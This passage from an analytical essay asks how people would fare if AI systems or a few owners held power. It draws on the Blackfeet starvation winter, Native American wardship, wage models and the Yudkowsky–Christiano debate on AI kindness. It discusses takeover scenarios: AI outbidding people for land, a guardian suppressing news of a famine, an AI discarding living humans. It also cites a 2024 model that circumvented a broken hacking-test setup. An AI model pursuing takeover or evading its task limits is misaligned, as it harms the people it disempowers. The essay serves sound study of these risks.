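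Anthropic argues that this structure protects its mission from investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the listing documents, in which the company calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that they may make decisions that hurt profits. If ordinary shareholders had control, they might stop the company giving away shares that would otherwise make them richer. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which legally requires its managers to consider wider interests as well as profit.

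I think this defence is right about investors, but it doesn't answer the critics. A structure that lets generous founders give away money over their investors' objections would also let less generous founders, or whoever replaced them, keep it over everyone else's. OpenAI has already abandoned a broadly similar promise, a cap on its investors' profits, while it still had regulators and customers to worry about.

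Giving people shares directly, as Musk prefers, avoids some of these problems because no committee decides each year whether they deserve more. Critics of this approach complain that Trump Accounts will do most for children whose parents can afford to add their own money. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has tried to correct for this by giving more than two million of her own shares, mostly to children aged 11 to 17 in poorer areas. At November's share price, each of those children would get another $127.

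## How do people fare as wards of a more powerful guardian?

Wards get food, housing and medicine directly from a guardian, such as a government department or an AI system. The guardian judges what is good for them, whereas people with an income can choose what to buy.

Wards are not always worse off than people with cash, since a guardian that knows more about medicine could keep them healthier than they would keep themselves. But a ward who gets the wrong thing can't exchange it. In 1884, the government agency that fed the Blackfeet people of Montana received 20,000 pounds of musty corn, though it had no mill to grind the corn and no livestock that needed it, according to *The Action of Congress in Regard to the Piegan Indians of Montana*, an 1885 pamphlet by the Indian Rights Association, a campaign group.

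### What the guardian values

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises several AI guardians that the physicist Max Tegmark imagines in his book *Life 3.0*. His "benevolent dictator" runs society openly and enforces strict rules. Poverty and disease have disappeared, and most people are glad of its rule. His "protector god" also wants people to be happy, but it hides so that they still feel in control of their lives. It has to let some preventable suffering continue, because ending all of it would reveal its existence. His "zookeeper" keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark compares them to pandas, which people keep in zoos designed mainly for the visitors.

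All three guardians have the resources to keep everyone in luxury. What people get depends on the weight *w* that the guardian gives to their welfare and on what it counts as welfare. Under the protector god, a patient might die of a disease that the dictator would have cured, even if both cared about her equally. The zookeeper mainly values having humans in its collection. It has a reason to keep them alive and breeding, which meets the lowest standard of provision, but it has little reason to make them comfortable and no reason to keep eight billion of them.

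Nobody has lived under an AI guardian, so the evidence must come from human guardians. The closest large case is the United States government's trusteeship over Native Americans.

### A ward that could not sue

By 1830 the Cherokees had a written constitution, courts, schools and farms. Treaties with the United States recognised their land. Georgia then passed laws that divided the land among its own counties, abolished Cherokee law and barred Cherokees from testifying in any case involving a white person. The Cherokees appealed to the president, who said he had no power to protect them. They then asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia.

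In *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the Cherokees' case. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that the Constitution let only foreign nations bring such a suit, and that the Cherokees were a "domestic dependent nation". He wrote that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian" and that they relied on its "kindness and its power". Marshall also doubted that judges could properly restrain Georgia's use of force.

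The Cherokees were as dependent as wards, but they could not ask a court to remove a bad guardian, as an ordinary ward can. In 1832 the Supreme Court held in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 the army marched the Cherokees west, and thousands of them died.

Being a ward also limited what a tribe could do with its own property. Under a later ruling, tribes could clear trees to farm, but they could not cut timber merely to sell it, because the government held the ultimate title to the land.

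### The starvation winter

The Blackfeet had lived mainly by hunting buffalo, and as the herds shrank they came to depend on government rations. In 1881 Congress voted $35,000 to support them. The federal Commissioner of Indian Affairs called this insufficient and asked for at least $50,000. He attached a warning from Colonel Thomas Ruger, the army commander in Montana, that the coming winter's supplies were entirely inadequate and that there was too little game to prevent starvation.

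The last buffalo hunt took place in 1882, according to *The Blackfeet*, an online history. At about that time, the official in charge of the reservation asked if the Blackfeet could cut some of their pine trees and trade the lumber for food. The law forbade it, which the Commissioner of Indian Affairs thought "absurd to the last degree", since the year's appropriation came to less than an ounce of beef and an ounce and a half of flour per person per day. He could only let the official ask friends in the East for donations.

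The Commissioner of Indian Affairs wrote in his 1883 report that cuts by Congress had already caused a great deal of suffering and that the game was nearly extinct. Farming would need irrigation ditches, which Congress had not funded.

For the year to June 1884, the Indian Office asked for $260,000 to feed and clothe about 14,000 people at several Montana agencies, including the Blackfeet. The request was too low because officials had assumed game would be as plentiful as before. Congress approved only $176,000, three months late. In November 1883, a government inspector, C. H. Howard, found Blackfeet children and adults dying from lack of food while thousands of cattle grazed around the reservation (Juneau and Juneau, 2014, *The Sacred Buffalo Vision*).

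The government then asked Congress for another $138,000. According to the Indian Rights Association, John Ellis, who chaired the House subcommittee on Indian spending, proposed $50,000, and the Senate raised this to $100,000. Ellis wrongly assured the House that his committee had already given every dollar requested, so the House rejected the increase. By the time he had corrected his mistake and Congress had approved the $100,000, two months had passed.

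The food still had to travel 150 to 200 miles by wagon over deep mud. Access Genealogy's *Blackfeet of Today*, written in about 1892 by a frequent visitor to the reservation, describes these months in the most detail. A new agent, Major Allen, was handing out one-seventh rations. One day he looked for food in 23 homes and found a rabbit in one, a steer's hoof in another, and nothing in the rest.

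Nobody knows how many people died. The Indian Rights Association estimated about 400 out of 2,400 to 2,600, or one in six. According to the Historical Marker Database's *Ghost Ridge*, a Blackfeet man called Almost-A-Dog reportedly cut 555 notches in a willow stick, one for each death. *Blackfeet of Today* reports 400 to 500 coffin burials near the agency alone and guesses that nearly as many people died in more distant camps. On that basis, a quarter to a third of the tribe starved.

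Coffin counts are a poor guide to the number of deaths. Juneau and Juneau quote a report from a month when the agency carpenter built 17 coffins but the doctor recorded six deaths. Some coffins held two bodies, and many families placed their dead in trees. The carpenter made 16 coffins in May 1884, yet the agent told the Indian Rights Association that he had issued four to six coffins a day for part of that spring and summer. A streptococcal epidemic also struck that winter. Some of its victims might have died even with enough to eat, although hunger would have made the infection more dangerous.

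Congress eventually voted $276,000 for the year, more than the Indian Office had first requested, but the money would have done far more good in the autumn. The federal government had a surplus of about $100 million that year, more than a thousand times the $84,000 that Congress had cut from the original request.

### Money held in trust

The government also managed property for individual Native Americans. From 1887 it divided much of the tribes' land into private plots, which it held in trust. It leased many of the plots to ranchers, loggers and oil companies and collected the rent, which it was supposed to pass on to the owners.

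A century later, officials could not say how much they had collected or whom they owed. Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, sued in 1996 on behalf of hundreds of thousands of account holders. The courts found that the government had failed in its duty to account for the money. In 1999 a judge held two cabinet secretaries in contempt because their departments had not produced the records he had ordered. The government had lost or destroyed many of those records.

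The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the deal the next year. About $1.5 billion went to the account holders and $1.9 billion to a programme for buying plots that were hard to use because they had passed to so many heirs. The plaintiffs had claimed tens of billions. Without the missing records, nobody can tell how close the settlement came to what the government owed.

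Cobell could hold the government to account in court, as the Cherokees could not, because by 1996 the courts would hear such a claim and the government would obey their rulings. The settlement still took 13 years, and many account holders died waiting.

### Health care for wards and others

The federal government still provides health care to Native Americans, partly because tribes gave up land in treaties that promised it. The table uses figures from the Indian Health Service's *2017 IHS Expenditures Per Capita* (2018), which cover medical spending in 2016 or 2017.

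| Programme | Main users | Spending per person | Does Congress cap yearly spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Health Service | Native Americans | $3,332 | Yes |
| Medicaid | People on low incomes | $7,789 | No |
| Veterans' health care | Former members of the armed forces | $8,759 | Yes |
| Medicare | People aged 65 and over | $12,829 | No |

The comparison with Medicare is unfair because Medicare mainly covers older people, who need more care. The GAO's *Indian Health Service* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that some patients use more than one programme, so the Indian Health Service's spending is only part of what they receive. Its patients are also younger on average, though they have higher rates of diabetes, alcoholism and fatal accidents.

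The GAO attributes part of the gap to Medicare and Medicaid being entitlements, which means the government has to pay more if more people fall ill. The Indian Health Service gets a fixed sum, so each additional patient leaves less for the others. But the veterans' health system also has a fixed budget and runs its own hospitals, and it spends 2.6 times as much per patient as the Indian Health Service. Veterans are older on average, which explains some of the difference. There are also far more of them, and politicians of both parties compete for their support.

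Native News Online recently reported that spending was still only about $4,000 a person, which is less than half of Medicaid's figure. It also reports that Congress gave the service $8.05 billion for 2026, while a working group of tribal representatives had recommended $63.04 billion. The National Tribal Budget Formulation Workgroup's *FY 2027 NTBFWG Budget Book* (2025) requests $18.5 billion for hospitals and clinics alone, about seven times what they received in 2024. These requests are an uncertain measure of need, because they come from the people who would receive the money. The $63 billion would be about $25,000 for each of the 2.5 million people the service is meant to cover, nearly twice Medicare's figure in the table. Old buildings account for some of that amount, and the service itself estimates that its facilities need more than $26 billion of construction.

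Native Americans have been citizens since 1924, and they can vote, sue and lobby. They no longer starve as they did in 1884. They are still worse provided for than most other Americans, and their life expectancy fell to about 65 years in 2021, during the pandemic.

### Why the guardian failed

Distance explains part of what happened to the Blackfeet. Congress set the budget from about 2,000 miles away, and people who saw the hunger acted sooner. Army officers at Fort Shaw provided fast teams of horses to pull the supply wagons, and one or two Montana merchants sent flour and bacon after the new agent promised to try to get them paid. But nearby ranchers made things worse by driving their herds onto the reservation to graze, and they ignored the tribe's protests.

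Bad information does not fully explain the small appropriations, because the commissioner had warned Congress in three successive annual reports that the Blackfeet needed more food. *Blackfeet of Today* attributes them to a false report that the tribe could nearly support itself. Washington took much longer to learn the effects of its decisions. According to Juneau and Juneau, in November 1884, a year after Howard's warning, the Indian Office asked the agent to send in the notched "death sticks" on which the camps had counted their dead.

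Responsibility was so divided that each official could blame another. The agent could hand out only what arrived, and the commissioner could buy only what Congress funded. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs wrote in 1884 that the suffering was due "directly and entirely" to late and inadequate appropriations. Ellis asked what the Indian Office had done with the last $100,000. Congress has since dealt with one part of this problem by approving some of the Indian Health Service's money a year ahead, so a late budget no longer stops its work.

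Nobody in Washington suffered for the shortfall either. The Blackfeet could not vote, and they had no work to withhold. They might have fought. In 1883 an agent elsewhere in Montana had warned, in a letter the Commissioner of Indian Affairs passed on to Congress, that without help the government would soon learn again whether it was "cheaper to feed or to fight Indians". But the Blackfeet stayed peaceful, and the commissioner praised them for it in the same report in which he admitted that many had starved.

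The guardian's own rules made all this more dangerous. The Blackfeet could have sold their timber if the government had left them alone. Instead, they had to ask permission, and officials who agreed that they should be allowed to sell it still had to refuse. Wardship can therefore be worse than neglect if the guardian takes control of people's property and then fails to provide for them.

### Friends with votes

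The Blackfeet nearly starved again the following winter. Congress had voted $243,000 for the Montana agencies instead of the $275,000 requested, and the Blackfeet agent had orders to use up his food by the end of March. Wagons could rarely get through between January and June. On 12 December 1884, a delegation from the Indian Rights Association asked Ellis for an immediate $50,000. He called the previous winter's starvation an "infamy" and promised to act as soon as the official request reached him. When it came, he refused, and remarked that the Indians had rather too many friends in Washington.

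The association sent the story to newspapers and urged the public to write to Congress. On 6 January the House approved the $50,000 unanimously and without debate, and the Senate agreed the next day. Congress then became more generous. In 1885 Atkins reported in the *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs* that the Blackfeet agent had more than enough supplies to last until the following June.

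Ellis seems to have yielded to pressure. He knew about the danger when he refused, and the main change three weeks later was that campaigners were blaming him by name. In his case, the Blackfeet benefited from the leverage of voters and newspaper readers. Other members may only have needed someone to alert them. An editorial in the New York *Tribune* took the unanimous vote as a sign that most of them had no wish to starve anyone. If so, their benevolence had not been enough to make them find out for themselves what was happening.

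Courts and elections protect wards by giving them allies whom a guardian can't ignore. A court that appoints a guardian for a disabled adult can usually demand accounts and replace a guardian who steals. A minister who lets children in state care go hungry may lose her job, because the children's relatives and other voters can punish her. Pensioners and children have such allies today.

The Blackfeet also had land that the government wanted. Under an agreement that Congress ratified in 1887, they sold much of it for $150,000 a year over ten years, which was more than their food cost. Part of the surplus went on cattle, and by 1892 nearly everyone in the tribe owned at least one cow. But the Blackfeet had only limited control over the money. One man, who was spending almost three days a week fetching his rations, asked for a storehouse nearer home. *Blackfeet of Today* describes how its writer,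 who said he talked to the Blackfeet as if they were children, questioned the man until he agreed that the money should go on cattle and tools.

If AI replaced labour and an AI system or a few owners controlled the army, most of these protections would weaken together. The association's members in Philadelphia had influence because congressmen needed votes and the good opinion of their neighbours. The members would themselves be wards under a guardian that needed neither. They could still publicise a famine, which might move a guardian that had overlooked it, but not one that already knew and had decided to withhold the food. Wards would then need help from someone else with power, such as a rival guardian or another group of owners.

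### A more capable guardian

A highly capable AI would have avoided several of the mistakes that killed the Blackfeet. It could have predicted the end of the buffalo, measured hunger in every home and moved food before the mud closed the roads. It would not have bought corn for people with no mill to grind it. If it managed trust accounts, it could record every payment.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about life under superintelligent AI, argues that a superintelligent guardian would provide very well for people within whatever resources it set aside for them. Supplying knowledge and good management would take it almost no effort, so the only limit would be the matter and energy it was willing to spare. Farm animals suffer because humans want something from them, but a mature superintelligence would need nothing from people and so would have no reason to exploit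 them.

The Blackfeet case complicates this last argument, because a guardian that does not need its wards has less reason to feed them as well as to exploit them. Congress cut the Blackfeet's rations to save money, not to extract anything from them, and their lack of usefulness made the cut easier.

The essay accepts that the AI would have to care about people at least slightly. It suggests that most humans would save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from extinction if doing so were safe and took few resources, and that AI trained on human writing might feel the same way about us. A commenter objects that a billionaire would not miss a couple of dollars but still doesn't give them to you. Another replies that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive.

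The winter of 1883–84 gives some support to both commenters. Feeding the Blackfeet would have cost a tiny fraction of the federal surplus, yet Congress failed to do it in time. But part of that failure was inattention, which a more capable guardian could avoid. An AI with the goodwill of an average congressman might have fed them all if it could notice every hungry person. An AI with Ellis's priorities in December would have measured the shortage exactly and still refused. It might also have suppressed news of the famine, unless its designers had found a way to make it keep its promises.

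Even an AI that wanted to save humanity might not save the people now alive. According to a reply under the essay, if people were in the way of a very stingy guardian, it could keep only human genetic data and an archive of the internet, then rebuild humanity later, when it was more convenient. This "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity". Such a guardian would value people much as Tegmark's zookeeper does, and greater competence would only help it preserve the species with fewer resources.

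## What happens to people whom the powerful simply disregard?

A power holder who was indifferent to people would not keep them even as a collector keeps specimens, and might never make a decision about them. How well they lived would depend on what they owned, what they could sell, and whether anyone richer had a use for the resources they needed to live.

Sellers in markets already disregard people sometimes. A landowner who switches from maize to biofuel crops has nothing against the people who ate the maize, but motorists pay him more.

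### How people could go hungry in a rich economy

Kulveit and colleagues describe an absolute disempowerment in which machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. The price of some necessities could then rise faster than people's incomes.

Suppose a family spends its whole income, Y, and L of that pays for the land that grows its food. If its income doubles, the price of that land rises fivefold, and other prices stay the same, the family has 2Y to spend, but the same purchases now cost Y + 4L. It is worse off if L was more than a quarter of Y.

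Some families could become poorer even if everyone's income doubled, if the cost of food land rose fivefold and other prices stayed the same. An American family that earns $40,000 and spends $500 of it on food land, through the price of its groceries, would then earn $80,000. Its old purchases would cost $42,000, so it would be much richer. A poor family elsewhere that earns $2,000 and spends $600 on food land would then earn $4,000, but its old purchases would cost $4,400, so it would have to eat less.

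The American family would not be safe forever. Suppose its income doubled while the price of land rose a hundredfold. The family would be worse off if more than about 1% of its original income had gone to land. Housing also uses land, so rents would rise too. But people would eat less meat as land became more expensive, and better technology might let people grow food in far less space.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that supply chains for goods for humans would decay. Suppose an insulin factory costs $100 million a year to run, plus $10 for each patient. With a million customers, it has to charge each $110 to break even. If nine in ten lose their incomes, it has to charge the rest $1,010. Some of them can't pay that, and as they drop out the price rises again, until the factory closes.

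Kulveit and colleagues link this decay to people's shrinking share of spending, but a factory needs enough customers, regardless of how much machines spend elsewhere. If the economy grew a hundredfold, people with 1% of all spending would still spend as much as the whole world does today, enough to support today's supply chains. Their share matters more for land, because they have to outbid the machines for a fixed supply.

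Some things might stay cheap. Kulveit and colleagues expect that thinking would cost little, so people might have virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that put them in a pleasant mood. A sick person might get an excellent diagnosis for free but be unable to afford the treatment.

In his essay *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually favours markets, disputes the investor Garry Tan's argument that open markets would serve people better than redistribution. Mowshowitz argues that falling prices would not help someone with no money, and that people whose work is worthless and who own no capital will either receive charity, from a government or from private donors, or die.

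### Why a job might not pay enough to live on

People with no land or savings could still offer their work. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country makes 30 of each for itself, Freedonians work 26 hours and Sylvanians work 50. If Freedonia instead makes all 60 buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonians work 25 hours and Sylvanians work 45. Both gain because Freedonia's speed advantage is larger for buns than for hot dogs.

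People will always have a comparative advantage in some work, but that doesn't guarantee the work will pay enough to live on. Some economists conclude that people will always have work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, quotes Joel Mokyr and two other economists, who in 2015 called it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in everything.

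The essay explains why with a horse and a tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles of haulage, and the tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. A farmer with three acres to plough gains by having the horse plough one of them, because that frees the tractor to do another 10 ton-miles. Suppose the horse costs $4 a day to keep. If haulage pays $1 a ton-mile, the horse earns him $10 a day and is worth keeping. If more tractors push the price of haulage down to 30 cents, the horse earns him only $3, and he is better off without it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

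Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same argument about people. He starts from a standard equation in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L and capital K:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*. Since *a* is less than 1, wages fall as labour becomes more plentiful. AI that can do any job in effect adds a huge number of workers. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, and AI multiplies the workforce by a thousand while the stock of factories, roads and tools grows only tenfold. Wages would fall to about 16% of their old level.

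If the factories and roads grew as fast as the workforce, wages would not fall in this example. Barnett therefore adds land, which nobody can accumulate. If labour and capital both grow by a factor *g* while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by g^(−c), where *c* is land's share of income. Trammell's estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income suggests this effect could be weak. With *c* at 0.05, hundredfold growth in labour and capital would lower wages by about a fifth, and millionfold growth would halve them. Wages would fall faster if machines could not easily substitute for land, because land's share would then rise.

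Better technology would push wages up in the meantime, and Barnett thinks they could well rise for many years after AI can do every job. But he doesn't expect technology to improve forever. Even growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, scarcity would push wages down.

Hunger used to set a floor under wages. When wages fell too low to live on, people died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. AI workers would remove that floor because they don't need food. Competition could push wages down to the cost of running an AI worker, which might be far below the cost of feeding a person.

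Barnett guesses, without deriving the odds from the equations, that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Wages might also fall with little warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while people do the tasks that machines can't, then collapse before machines have taken over all of those tasks.

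Low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett points out that people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in the optimistic view. Their view may be correct for people who own shares or have a government that taxes on their behalf, but neglected people have neither.

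### What happened to working horses

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created more work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 to one within about three years. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

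The petrol engine could eventually replace horses in almost every job. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. By 1956, about two thirds of the farms that still used working animals used them fewer than ten days a year.

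Horses also lost the land that fed them. In 1915, feeding America's horses and mules took about 93 million acres of cropland, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Over the four decades to 1920, these animals ate the crops from more than a quarter of harvested cropland. As tractors replaced them, farmers could use that land for other things. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear for people, though demand for the horses' land fell before anyone took it away.

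Farmers kept replacing horses even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. The horse essay's author suggests in a comment that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's time, had not fallen in the same way. People also need more than food, so cheap groceries would not be enough if rent and medicine stayed expensive.

Most of the unwanted horses did not go straight to the slaughterhouse. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected plants to become animal food, according to Csorba. The share rose to almost half by 1956. Olmstead and Rhode, whom the horse essay quotes, think many farmers kept old horses partly out of attachment. This slight benevolence protected living horses, but the population still declined because those farmers seldom replaced an old horse when it died.

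The analogy with horses is weak in one important way, because a horse's owner decides whether it works, breeds or dies. People can own land and shares, save their wages while they still have them, and have children without an employer's permission. People with property would have much less to fear from machines that replace their labour than horses had from tractors.

AI might also lower the cost of living across the board, which tractors did not do for horses. The horse essay accepts that this weakens the comparison, and replies with a small model. Most work needs equipment, and investors choose between equipping people and building robots that work alone. If the returns to capital are a third of income, wages fall unless the technology that helps people improves at least a third as fast as the robots. If robots improved by 10% a year and the technology that helps people by 1.5%, wages would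 fall by about 2.75% a year and halve in 25 years, because investors would keep moving equipment from people to robots.

Some horses still work, mostly in jobs that only a horse can do, such as racing and pony rides. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, also plough with horses because they choose not to use tractors. A commenter under the essay jokes that, from a horse's point of view, the Amish are a superintelligence that shares its values.

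### Could people keep an economy of their own?

If machines had no use for people's work, people could still work for one another. Farmers could feed teachers, who could teach the farmers' children. AI doesn't make soil less fertile or people less skilled. So if people kept all the land, energy and tools they have today, they should be able to live about as well as they do now, whatever the machines were doing elsewhere. Christiano has made a similar point, that if property were really secure, people could ignore the race to build AI and live on what they owned.

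People whom the powerful disregard would need a lot of land to provide for themselves. The world grows crops on roughly 1.6 billion hectares, or about 0.2 hectares per person, and uses even more land for grazing. They would also need energy, metals and fertiliser, and enough people to support complicated industries. A separate economy of a few hundred thousand people probably could not make its own microchips and vaccines, though one of eight billion could.

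Most people don't own the land that feeds them. In a valley where ten families own all the fields and another ninety live by working for them or selling them things, a data centre company might offer the owners five times what the fields earn from crops. If the ten families accept, they become rich, and the other ninety lose their food and their customers, even though nobody has robbed them. To survive in such a market, a separate economy among the people left out would need land that its members could not sell or lease to outsiders, either because they owned it jointly or because the law forbade it.

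A rule like that can also trap people. The Blackfeet starved next to timber they were not allowed to sell. Banning permanent land sales but letting people sell what the land produces would avoid the worst of this.

Competition from cheap machine-made goods is a limited threat. A human potter can't match a robot's price, but her neighbours can buy the robot's pots only if they have something to offer in exchange. If the sellers have no use for the neighbours' work, they will accept their money only if it can buy the neighbours' land or minerals. People might still trade away their land for cheap goods until they could no longer feed themselves.

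A separate economy would also need protection, because its land would be worth more to the machines than its trade. Yudkowsky notes that comparative advantage never guaranteed that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. Georgia took the Cherokees' land even though they had farms, courts and a treaty.

Legally owning property might give people little protection against AI. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that you "might as well write 'I OWN YOU' on an index card in crayon". Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems could own property, they would invest it better than people and end up with nearly everything. They might also agree to respect one another's property while seizing people's, as powerful groups have often done to powerless ones. An indifferent power holder would enforce people's property rights only if it gained something, for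 instance if it feared that ignoring them would make its own less secure.

The Amish show that a partly separate economy can last inside a much richer one. But they sell food and furniture to outsiders, buy land at market prices and rely on American courts and police. The government could take their farms at any time but chooses not to.

### Would a vastly richer AI spare a sliver?

A power holder might have so much that leaving people alone would cost almost nothing. Some technology optimists argue that superintelligent AI would have no need of Earth because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky wrote his essay to refute them. He imagines AI systems building a Dyson shell, a vast structure around the Sun that would capture all its light. The share of that light which now falls on Earth is

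(Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Leaving a gap in the shell for Earth would therefore reduce the AI's energy supply by about half a billionth. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but he won't send it to you. He could spend it on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky says that almost everything depends on whether he wants to.

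Trade would not help either. Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for an ordinary cookie, since he can buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, an AI could get more of what it valued by keeping the sunlight for its own use than by trading it for people's work.

Yudkowsky also explains why an AI would pursue the last half billionth. Companies train AI on increasingly hard problems, which rewards persistence, and an AI that stopped early would be less profitable than one that kept going. He cites a 2024 OpenAI model that was given a hacking test in which the target system had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and get the answer. This is evidence that AI systems can be persistent, but it doesn't bear on whether a persistent system would care about people.

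Owners who cared only slightly about other people would still give enough to provide well for them. In the simple model of giving used earlier for dictators, an owner who puts a tiny weight *w* on other people's welfare gives away a share of about *w*. The table shows what different shares of the Sun's output would provide.

| Share of the Sun's output | Power (terawatts) | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
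| 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.8 | The 100 watts that each of 8 billion human bodies runs on |
| 10⁻¹² (a trillionth) | 380 | Roughly 20 times the world's present energy use |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 170,000 | All the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| 10⁻⁶ (a millionth) | 380 million | About 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth |

Christiano had already argued that this much kindness was plausible, in an exchange with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weak agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources that way. Humans are the only intelligent species we can observe, so he finds it odd to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind.

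He also doubted that training would remove such a small amount of kindness, since it would use almost none of an AI's resources. If an AI ended up with a mixture of many preferences, as people do, at least one of them would be more likely to be kind. Developers also train AI on human writing and reward it for treating people well. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that people became kind through a series of accidents, such as having to trade favours with neighbours. Christiano answers that a long list of separate causes suggests that kindness is common, because other minds would have their own causes of kindness.

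Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Indifference accounts for only part of that risk. People might also die in the fighting, or AI systems that cared slightly about them might fail to agree on a way to avoid killing them.

Soares granted that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their wishes in exactly the right way. But he thought there were too many wrong ways to satisfy them. For example, an AI could grant people's wishes immediately, and all but the most careful would wish for something that ruined them. It isn't clear what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean, or whether the baby should grow up.

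Soares also doubted that humans have the kind of kindness Christiano describes. He thought that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it asked for. An AI might likewise use its trillionth of resources on something it preferred that only resembled helping people, such as replacing them with creatures that were easier to please. Arguing that helping people would take few resources does not answer this objection, because the AI would be choosing between two uses of the same small share.

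Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help someone first ask what that person wants, and would notice if the person didn't want to be murdered. A kind AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human welfare to leave people alive and let them run their own affairs. Another participant added that anyone unsure how to help an alien species could just leave it alone.

The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that an AI with alien goals would keep existing people alive and change them to suit those goals. He put the chance of something like this at one in a thousand or more. Christiano's reply seems stronger on the question of survival, since leaving people alone takes much less understanding than improving their lives. Soares's worry is harder to dismiss if the AI tries to do more than leave people alone.

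Later participants argued that a small positive *w* protects people only if the AI has no stronger desire that conflicts with their welfare. People probably spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend far more on eating them. A cow would be better off if humans neither cared about cows nor wanted to eat beef. Others expected competition between AI systems to wear down such slight kindness over time.

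Language models split money generously in dictator games, which slightly supports Christiano's view, but the money was imaginary, so they gave up nothing. Another participant argued that even slight kindness would take a lot of computing power, because an AI would have to consider people in every plan it made.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on the central point more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep humanity alive could do so with 800 gigawatts, and says that the Solar System wouldn't even need to be large. Christiano doesn't claim that an AI with no kindness at all would keep humanity alive just because doing so takes few resources. They disagree about whether *w* is likely to be zero or very slightly above zero.

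Yudkowsky's example of Arnault doesn't settle the question. Billionaires ignore almost every request from strangers, but they do give. Even the Amazon stock that Bezos gave away in 2026, less than 0.3% of his stake, was millions of times larger as a share than $77 is of Arnault's wealth (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). Yudkowsky says he wasn't denying that Arnault does good, only showing that nobody can count on him for $77 toward a purpose he doesn't care about. Much therefore depends on whether an AI would have a particular reason to notice humanity among billions of possible causes. An AI would have learned from people's writing and built its civilisation on Earth, so it is more likely to have such a reason than Arnault is when a random stranger writes to him.

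An AI with a *w* of zero might still spare people for strategic reasons, to which Christiano gives more weight than to kindness for its own sake. For instance, it might treat weak species well so that stronger civilisations elsewhere would treat it well in return. People would then be relying on the leverage of civilisations they could not know existed.

An AI that spared Earth could lose time as well as sunlight. One participant estimated that working around Earth, and building first from the Moon, Mercury and asteroids, would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month. Christiano thought that was roughly right. For a patient AI with a ten-billion-year project, a month is less than a hundred-billionth of the total. But an AI that valued each year's results 30% more than the next year's would lose about 2% of everything it cared about. To accept the delay, it would need a *w* of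 around 0.02, about fifty million times the goodwill needed to leave a gap in the shell.

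## How long does goodwill last when nobody can enforce it?

A power holder that feeds people this year can stop next year. The philosopher Philip Pettit considers a version of this problem in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), where a kindly master lets his slave do whatever he likes. The slave gets his way only because the master wants him to, so he depends on the master's will "remaining a goodwill". Pettit compares the master to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. Someone whose employer can fire her at will is in a similar position, even if the employer never uses the power and would rather not have it.

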